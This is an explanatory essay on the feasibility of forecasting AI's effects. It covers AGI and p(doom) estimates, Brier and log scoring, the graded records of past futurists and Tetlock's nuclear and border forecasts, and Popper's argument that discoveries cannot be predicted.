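# Can the impact of AI on civilisation be forecast? Expert predictions, probabilities of extinction, bets and policy

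## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast judged?

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict, usually with dates and probabilities, what artificial intelligence will be able to do and what its consequences will be. AI researchers, economists, company executives and amateurs with good track records all make forecasts, and their answers differ widely. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected these figures and reported Hinton's comment that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

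This spread comes partly from real disagreement about the future and partly from people using the same words for different questions. The second cause is easier to clear up.

### Ability, effects and extinction

Forecasts about AI address three different questions: when it will reach a given ability, what it will then do to society, and whether it will cause human extinction. One answer does not determine the others, although people often conflate the questions. Someone could, without contradiction, expect machines to match human professionals within five years, expect economic growth to rise by only about one percentage point, and put the chance of extinction at less than one in a thousand.

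The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it around 2050.

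A looser definition gives a very different number. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, because we cannot even infer from exam results whether AI will replace workers.

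Forecasts of AI's effects need a different measure from forecasts of its abilities. The same panel ranked AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average the experts gave a 35% chance to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the top level, where Silver places the rise of humans. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated ability from effects more fully by fixing the level of AI progress and asking what the US economy would then do. Even in their fastest scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, which is high but has precedents after the Second World War. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about how very capable AI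 affects an economy, and less came from different beliefs about the speed of progress. A reliable date for AGI would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the probability that AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The threshold is far short of extinction, and quoting the 10% alone omits the condition that progress is rapid. Someone who accepted both figures and thought slow and rapid progress were equally likely, with no other possibility, would put the overall probability at 6%.

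### Transformative AI, existential risk and p(doom)

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, named both the agricultural and the industrial revolutions as the standard. He also offered conditions that are easier to check, such as AI that can do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Unlike AGI, which is defined by what a system can do, transformative AI is defined by its effects on society. A system that only sped up science could be transformative while lacking many human abilities, so forecast dates for the two are not interchangeable.

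Readers tend to take "transformative AI" to mean a smaller change than Karnofsky intended. His colleague Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, attributed this to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the original industrial revolution is far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

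Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Bostrom (2013) divides it into four classes: humanity goes extinct, survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a dismal form that nobody can repair, or reaches it in good shape and later ruins its prospects. A world regime that blocked technological change forever would therefore count even if it killed no one, while a war that killed most of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so what makes extinction a catastrophe is that it comes early.

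P(doom) is an informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to Axios, some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The period also varies. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argues for dropping the term and lists death within 5 to 10 years, death within 80 to 200 years, and death shortly after AGI or superintelligence arrives, assuming it does.

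A forecast can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which 169 experts and superforecasters judged threats to humanity, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. Forecasters also disagreed when they answered the same question. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.38%.

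### The vocabulary of probability

Someone waiting outside a cinema who is 70% sure that her friend will arrive before the film starts has a credence of 70%. A credence describes a person's state of knowledge, and it can mix ignorance with real chance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks a single number hides the difference between the two. Bostrom uses "probability" in a stricter sense, roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available.

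A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new case. A car insurer pricing a policy might start with all the drivers in the customer's city, then narrow the set by age and type of car. The base rate is how often the event has happened in that set. If 4 in every 100 of those drivers crashed last year, the base rate is 4%.

The choice of reference class can change the base rate a lot. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons. They left out implausible candidates such as Iceland and Fiji. Over 25 years the answer was yes to 5 of the remaining 42 questions, a base rate of 12%. The same history would have given a far lower base rate if they had included every country.

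A hazard rate is the chance that something happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. For a refrigerator that still runs today, the hazard rate is the chance that it breaks down within the year, which is higher for a twenty-year-old machine than for a new one.

Forecasters are also judged on calibration and discrimination. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she says 70%. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, she could say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts would not help anyone tell which days were more likely to be wet. Discrimination usually gets worse the further ahead forecasters look. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days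 ahead could separate what would happen from what would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

### Scoring rules

Comparing forecasters requires a way to grade a probability against a yes-or-no outcome. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the best-known method in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its usual form for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The log score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better on both measures.

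Suppose one forecaster says 90% and another says 60%. The last row shows someone who always says 50%.

| Stated probability | Brier score if it occurs | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it occurs | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the event occurs, the bolder of the two forecasters wins easily, but if it doesn't, she loses by more than she would have won by. A single event cannot show which forecaster is better, since events given a 90% probability should still fail to occur one time in ten.

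Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance but says 90% to sound decisive, her expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Saying 60% would have given her a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

The rules differ most for forecasts near 0 or 1. A Brier score cannot be worse than 1, but a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite log score, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterwards. Tetlock and colleagues had to change every forecast of 0 to 0.01 before they could use the log score.

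The average Brier score over many forecasts also splits into two parts, one for calibration and one, called refinement, that reflects discrimination. In the nuclear forecasts, specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057, and calibration accounted for only 0.002 and 0.003 of those scores. Nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from being better at telling the risky countries from the safe ones.

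Neither the Brier score nor the log score is much use for checking very small probabilities. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% has a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million scores practically zero, although one risk is ten thousand times the other. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They estimate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse using the log score, and a trillion using the Brier score.

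### Risk over many years

Small yearly risks build up. If the chance of an event is f in each year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − f, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − f) multiplied by itself T times. The chance that the event happens at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in a century is 63.4%, because the chance of a hundred years without it is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or 36.6%. Tetlock and colleagues use this case, with nuclear war as the event, to show two common mistakes. Some people add the yearly risks and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%.

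The formula holds only if the hazard is constant and the years are independent, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI. The panel's median expert forecasts of mass death in a world of rapid progress were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Read as one person's view, they imply a hazard of about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.1% a year afterwards.

The risks in different years are not independent for a forecaster who is unsure of the annual hazard. Suppose she thinks it equally likely to be zero or 2%. Her risk for next year is 1%, and her risk over the century is half of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 43%. Someone certain that the hazard is 1% a year would agree with her about next year but put the risk over the century at about 63%. Her figure is lower because each safe year makes it more likely that the hazard is zero.

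### What "feasible" can mean

Whether forecasting is feasible depends on the standard used. The weakest standard is beating chance, which for yes-or-no questions usually means a Brier score below 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Meeting this standard shows little skill when the events are rare. Someone who said "no" to all 42 of the 25-year nuclear questions would have scored 0.12 without knowing anything about nuclear weapons.

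A stricter test is whether forecasts beat a simple baseline. Meteorologists have long used this test. *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972), from the US weather agency NOAA, reports that forecasts are usually compared with climatology (the average for the season) or persistence (the assumption that tomorrow will be like today). For AI, the natural equivalents are no change and a continuation of the recent trend. A strong trend is a hard baseline to beat, and an expert who predicts rapid progress when progress is already rapid may have added nothing to it.

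The remaining requirement is that forecasts be good enough to use in choosing between actions. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished this from accuracy. He called the match between forecasts and events "quality" and the benefit to forecast users "value". He warned that the relation between the two is nonlinear and that better quality may not always bring more value.

A forecast can pass one of these tests and fail another. Imagine a gardener who covers his seedlings whenever the chance of frost is above 10%, the point at which covering them becomes worthwhile. If his weather service improves and forecasts 60% instead of 40% on nights when frost comes, its score improves, but he covers the seedlings either way. If he has only the local base rate of 15%, his forecast can't beat the baseline because it is the baseline, but it is enough for him to decide to cover the seedlings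 every night.

The tests are also easier to apply to some questions about AI than to others. Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked within a few years, and if the definition is tight, anyone can score them against a trend. Forecasts of social effects take longer to check, and even when economic figures are available, people will disagree about how much of the change was due to AI. Extinction forecasts can't be scored directly in time to be useful. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be compatible with a risk of 10% or 0.1%, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to score the forecast. Anyone who wants to act on such a number has to judge it by the argument behind it or by the forecaster's record on other kinds of questions.

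## How accurate have forecasts of ten years or more been?

Few past long-range forecasts were put in a form that anyone can grade. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, met this problem when he tried to work out how far his foundation, Open Philanthropy, should rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He found a few studies that graded large collections of old forecasts and commissioned another from the researchers behind one of them, but concluded that he could learn little from any of them. Stronger evidence has appeared since, but it covers only nuclear weapons and national borders.

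### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Some old forecasts are precise enough to check easily. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. A forecast from 1964 is harder to check because it said that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the growth of the internet could have made this true in several different decades, depending on whether wide access means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

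Even a precise forecast can be hard to check decades later. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. The graders found city populations for some years but not for 2000, so they had to guess the missing figures.

Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Most of the old exercises also lacked a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time, so a high hit rate may only mean that the forecasts were easy.

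The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range studies ever checked whether the forecasts had come true.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

About 45% of the 100 technology forecasts Richard Albright assessed from *The Year 2000* were accurate, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published the book, one of the most respected works of professional futurism, in 1967. They listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Albright published eight experts' ratings of each prediction, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for one that made them wonder what the pair had been thinking. He counted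 a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better.

The experts gave the best ratings to forecasts about cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers. They gave the worst to those about human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive missile defence. They could not agree on some entries, including one about new techniques for keeping fit, because the wording was too loose.

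Whether 45% is a poor result depends partly on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, which could mean that they expected that many to come true or only that they thought that many had a good chance of doing so. Muehlhauser looked for the answer in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener suggested betting odds for these of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. The hundred more likely innovations must then have had probabilities above 83%.

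On that reading, they were far too confident. If they had given every prediction a 90% probability and 45% had come true, their average Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same 45%. He agrees that past futurists were overconfident but thinks many still made interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. To test this, he asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions in the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these three because they were famous for their fiction rather than for accurate predictions.

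Arb searched about a third of the writers' nonfiction for predictions that had some bearing on technology. The table shows the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky excludes ambiguous cases and near misses when he calculates the share that came true. The last column shows the share if they all count as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right (Karnofsky) | Share right if ambiguous cases count as wrong |
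|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did badly, especially on the predictions Arb considered difficult, of which he got 1 right and 16 wrong. Arb's own verdict on the three was that they weren't great but weren't terrible either (Leech, 2022, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*).

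The software engineer Dan Luu thinks futurists have a bad record, and he counts it as evidence against present-day attempts to predict the distant future (Linch 2022, *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*). Luu mostly graded different people, taken from a Wikipedia list of well-known futurists, and the best of those he could score got about 10% of their predictions right. He took each prediction as written and counted near misses as wrong. He refused to grade statements that could hardly turn out false, such as saying that something "may well" happen, and complained that Arb had marked some of these as right.

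Karnofsky and Luu both assessed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions but disagreed about how to score them. Volunteers had rated the predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009 and 2019. For the 2019 set, "false" ratings outnumbered "true" ones by almost three to one, and Karnofsky called the whole record between mediocre and fine. Luu objected that Karnofsky had counted ratings when he should have counted predictions. When Luu averaged the ratings for each of the 105 predictions about 2019, only three came out as true.

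Strictness about near misses explains only a small part of the gap between the two. Even if every doubtful case counts as wrong, Asimov's share of correct predictions falls from 44% to 35%, still far above 10%. Most of the difference must come from whom they graded and what they accepted as a prediction. Results also depend on who does the grading. Spicer's *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report* used a language model to extract and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of them matched predictions in Arb's data, and seven of those got the same score. Ten is a small sample, but three disagreements in ten would be enough to turn a mediocre record into a good one.

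Deciding what to compare a hit rate with is harder. Karnofsky says he has no benchmark and goes by how surprising the predictions seem to him. Asimov's 44% hit rate would be extraordinary if a well-informed reader in 1964 would have given each of his claims a 5% chance, but his predictions would have added nothing if that reader would have given them even odds. Karnofsky also mentions two other studies of old forecasts, with overall accuracies of 76% and 37%, and says he can't interpret them without knowing how hard the questions were.

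His evidence counts against the view that nobody can say anything sensible about technology decades ahead. It is much less help in deciding which of today's predictions to believe, because Asimov wrote about hovering cars and the exploration of Mars in the same year and with seemingly equal confidence.

### Experts and chimpanzees

A fairer test needs precise questions, stated probabilities and a baseline from the start. The psychologist Philip Tetlock set one up in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions, mostly about politics and economics one to five years ahead. Tetlock compared their predictions with random guessing (the "dart-throwing chimpanzee"), which gives each outcome of a three-way question a one-in-three chance.

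Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner reported in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing. Many people remember the result as proof that experts are no better than chimpanzees, which slightly understates the experts' accuracy. The more damaging finding was that the average expert did slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same.

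The average also hid a difference between two styles of thinking. Experts who explained everything with one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, were very sure of themselves and less accurate than the chimpanzee. Foxes, who drew on many sources and often changed direction mid-argument, were more accurate than the chimpanzee and sometimes more accurate than the simple rule.

Only a few of the project's ten-year forecasts and none of its 25-year ones had come due by 2005, so it could not have shown that forecasting is hopeless beyond five years, although people also cite it as evidence of this. Tetlock encouraged the pessimism in a class published by Edge (2015), where he said that five years out it was very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than the chimpanzee. Muehlhauser looked up the scores in the book and found that accuracy declined towards chance over longer periods, but by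 less than he had assumed when he first heard the claim.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The project also included a few questions that nobody could settle until 2022. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible changes to national borders, whether by secession or by force or negotiation between states. Tetlock and colleagues classed people as experts if they had seriously studied the subject. The 1988 group had four nuclear experts, and the 1997 group had 11 nuclear experts and nine border experts.

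Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 23% of the border questions and 12% of the nuclear ones. The table gives the average Brier scores. The "base rate" column shows the score a forecaster would have got by using the actual frequency of such changes as the probability in every case. This baseline is hard to beat because nobody could have known that frequency in 1988 or 1997.

| Subject | Years ahead | Always "no change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
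|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts were more accurate than the others at every horizon. On borders, the experts averaged 0.097, slightly worse than the non-experts' 0.092, a difference that could be due to chance.

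In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the average forecasts for each country, which show where nuclear experts did better than non-experts. Looking 25 years ahead, the experts put the chance of becoming a nuclear power at 75% for India, 72% for North Korea and 71% for Pakistan, and all three went on to test weapons. The non-experts gave each of them slightly more than 50%. The experts also gave lower probabilities than the non-experts for most of the countries that stayed non-nuclear, such as Taiwan (1% against 7%) and Iraq (37% against 49%). Their worst mistake was giving Iran 52%.

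Nuclear specialists raised fewer false alarms than non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the opposite, because specialists have a professional interest in alarming people. When experts put the chance of a country acquiring nuclear weapons above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

The average Brier score got worse by about 0.002 for each additional year ahead in forecasts about nuclear weapons, and by about 0.005 in forecasts about borders. This is partly because more countries change in 25 years than in five, and the baselines get worse too. The border forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at five years, but only about an eighth lower at 25.

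Forecasts can also be scored by how often a country where the event happened received a higher probability than one where it didn't, a measure that depends less on the base rate. Guessing would score 50%. The nuclear experts scored 98% at five years and 97% at 25, while the non-experts fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, both experts and non-experts fell from about 86% to about 75%.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested a reason for the contrast, which Tetlock and colleagues largely accept. The requirements for building a bomb are well understood and include the technical means and a government that wants one badly enough to put up with sanctions, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. Treisman expects expertise to help most when the causes are regular but not obvious to everyone.

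This is an explanation after the fact, but at least one forecaster was already reasoning this way in 1997. The forecaster wrote that powerful forces deterred many states that could build a nuclear bomb, but that sanctions would not stop South Asia or North Korea. In the forecaster's view, India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

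### How much the 25-year result can bear

The evidence for the nuclear experts' skill is thin. It comes from at most 15 experts and, more importantly, three countries. The five positive outcomes at 25 years count Pakistan and North Korea twice each, because both appear in the 1988 and 1997 questions. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate observations, although someone who was right about Pakistan over ten years was very likely to be right about it over 25.

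Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that would give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They wanted things that change slowly, with 5% to 25% of cases changing over 25 years, and they concede that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history. A sceptic can therefore call the nuclear result a fluke, and a believer in forecasting can blame the border result on haste, because forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. To stop both sides from explaining away future results, Tetlock and colleagues propose that each side stake its reputation on predicting them in advance.

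The experts' lead also depended on how events turned out. If Iran had built a bomb, their lead would have grown slightly, because they had rated Iran a little more dangerous than the non-experts did. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the non-experts put it at 13%. The experts scored better because no nuclear war broke out in that time, and they would have scored worse than the non-experts if one had.

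### What carries over to AI

AI changes quickly, and Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster where the rate of events is unstable. They think the best forecasters may be especially vulnerable to this. The nuclear experts' forecasts for 10 and 25 years came closest to what the compounding formula gives for a constant hazard. That worked well from 1997 to 2022, but it would work poorly for a technology whose progress suddenly speeds up or stalls.

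The lack of base rates is probably a bigger obstacle. The nuclear experts had a list of countries to rank, and they could base their probabilities on decades in which new nuclear powers had appeared only occasionally. Someone who forecasts whether AI will transform the world economy by 2050 has only one world to judge, so she has to get the level of the probability right. There is no historical record of transformative AI to guide her, so she has to borrow a reference class from some other technology, and that choice may matter more than her skill.

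Karnofsky reasonably argues that people who forecast transformative AI should be more accurate than Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, who wrote down their predictions casually. The AI forecasters have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports and trained themselves in calibration. Training does seem to help, though the 8–12% improvements that Tetlock and colleagues cite were only on short-range questions. But the nuclear experts did well at a minute per country, while the border experts worked at much the same pace and gained nothing from their expertise. Understanding the causes seems to have mattered more than time spent. Luu similarly complains that stating a probability in an AI forecast adds little if the main input to the calculation is a guess.

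Some questions about AI do resemble the nuclear ones. To forecast which countries will be able to make the most advanced chips in ten years, an engineer could start by listing what such a factory needs and ruling out the countries that have no way to get it. Forecasting when AI will be able to do most human jobs is different, because there is no agreed list of what that would take, and it may require discoveries that no one has made yet.

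## Can scientific discoveries be predicted?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can foresee discoveries, and that the future of humanity is therefore unpredictable. The book criticised Marxists and others who believed they had found the laws of history. If Popper was right, nobody can make reliable long-range forecasts of transformative AI, because its arrival and effects both depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

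### Popper's argument

Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict this growth by rational or scientific methods. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history, so there can be no theory of history to match theoretical physics. Masrani quotes the argument in full in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, including Popper's qualification that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. Popper rules out predicting only those developments that new knowledge could change.

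The claim that knowledge shapes history is hard to deny. A historian in 1930 could not have forecast the politics of the 1950s without knowing about the atomic bomb. Critics mostly dispute the claim that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow. Popper defended it by arguing that if we knew today what we will only discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it.

Popper also had a proof, which he set out in *The Open Universe* and credited to a suggestion from the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose a computer holds all the laws of nature and a complete description of itself, and someone asks it what it will print at noon tomorrow. The answer depends on every calculation the computer makes before noon, including those it makes to find the answer. It has to go through all of them, so it cannot finish the prediction before noon. Popper thought the same was true of a human scientist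 and of a whole society of scientists who share their results, which would mean that no society can predict its own future knowledge.

The proof rules out a complete prediction, but forecasters rarely need one. A pupil about to multiply 4,718 by 356 can't know the answer until she works it out, but she can already tell that it will be even and have seven digits, and that she will have it within a couple of minutes.

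### Laws and trends

Masrani uses Popper to argue against longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a top moral priority, and against the AI forecasts that longtermists rely on. His main point is that laws differ from trends. The law of gravitation holds everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. Trends stop, so it would be a mistake to expect a child who is one foot tall at one and two feet tall at two to be fifty feet tall at fifty. Masrani thinks people make the same mistake when they extrapolate the growth of computing power to predict when superintelligence will arrive. He gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction.

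He was answering Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had objected to an earlier essay in the series. Daniel granted that Popper might be right in some technical sense of "predict". But in the everyday sense, he argued, the proof would also make social and economic development unpredictable, and nobody concludes that planning for it is pointless. He thought AI was harder to forecast than the climate, but that the two tasks were of the same kind. In both cases people can say what follows if a trend continues, such as when a computer as powerful as the brain will be affordable if prices keep falling.

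Masrani is right that the greenhouse effect will not stop working, but a temperature forecast for 2100 also needs a figure for emissions. That figure depends on future inventions, because they affect how cheap batteries and solar panels become. Climate scientists therefore make a separate forecast for each assumed path of emissions, which is the conditional kind of prediction that Popper allowed. AI forecasters can do the same with the price of computing. But they have no law for predicting what a machine with a given amount of computing power will be able to do, whereas climate scientists can use physics to calculate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide warms the planet. The two fields differ in how much of their reasoning rests on well-tested theory, which is closer to Daniel's position than to Masrani's.

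In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) also held that the critique goes too far, and discussed how to study the long-run future through claims that evidence could refute. Some forecasts about future knowledge already meet that standard. The laws of thermodynamics support the forecast that no one will ever build a perpetual-motion machine, and a single working machine would refute it.

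### Predicting a solution without having it

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* criticises Popper's short defence. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have later but don't have now, then by definition nobody has it now. A professor could similarly tell a class that nobody can know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, but this wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that the future will bring a great deal that nobody expects, but argues that we know this from experience and couldn't have learned it from logic alone. It also notes that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to build a set.

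The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Popper and thinks we can't even give decent probabilities for an event, to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed with him when a 2012 poll asked when someone would settle whether P equals NP. The question is whether a computer that can quickly check a solution, such as a completed sudoku, can always find one quickly too. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, he wrote that he could not even choose between decades, centuries and millennia.

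He was about as sure that P does not equal NP as he was that a 500-foot marmoset from Venus would not devour him the next day. He could therefore predict what a proof would show, but not when anyone would find it.

Even his uncertainty about the date amounts to a rough forecast. Someone who thinks an answer is equally likely to take 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000 years or 1,000 to 10,000 years is giving a one-in-three chance that it will come within a century. Deutsch would reply that there is no reason to choose those three ranges over any others. The best way to answer that objection is to find out how long such problems have taken in the past.

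### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because physicists transformed atoms by firing charged particles at them, and so few hit a nucleus that the experiments used far more energy than they released.

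The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*. Soon afterwards, by some accounts the next day, he thought of a way round the problem while walking in London. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, then eight. Szilard did not know which element would do this, and wrongly suspected beryllium, but he applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found at the end of 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942.

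Szilard predicted that an invention was possible without knowing the discovery that would make it work, which should be impossible on a strict reading of Popper. Rutherford was right about the method he described, but he wrongly treated the failure of known methods as evidence about methods nobody had thought of.

People still tell this story because Rutherford was proved wrong so quickly, which makes it a poor guide to how often experts are wrong. Few people remember the many physicists who dismissed an idea that then came to nothing. Optimists have also been wrong. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within two decades, but no fusion plant was supplying electricity by 1975 or for decades after. In Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), the computer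 scientist Lance Fortnow compared someone who expects a surprise because there have been surprises before to someone who expects to win the lottery because other people have won it.

In July 2026 someone who posts under the name Myk wrote a story in which the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, is solved on 21 November 2026. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November, and independent checkers confirmed it the next day. The blogger Zvi credits Myk with the prediction in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. But the same story also says that Gödel "falls" in February 2027, and thousands of people were posting guesses about AI that summer, so the match may be chance.

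### The half-life of a conjecture

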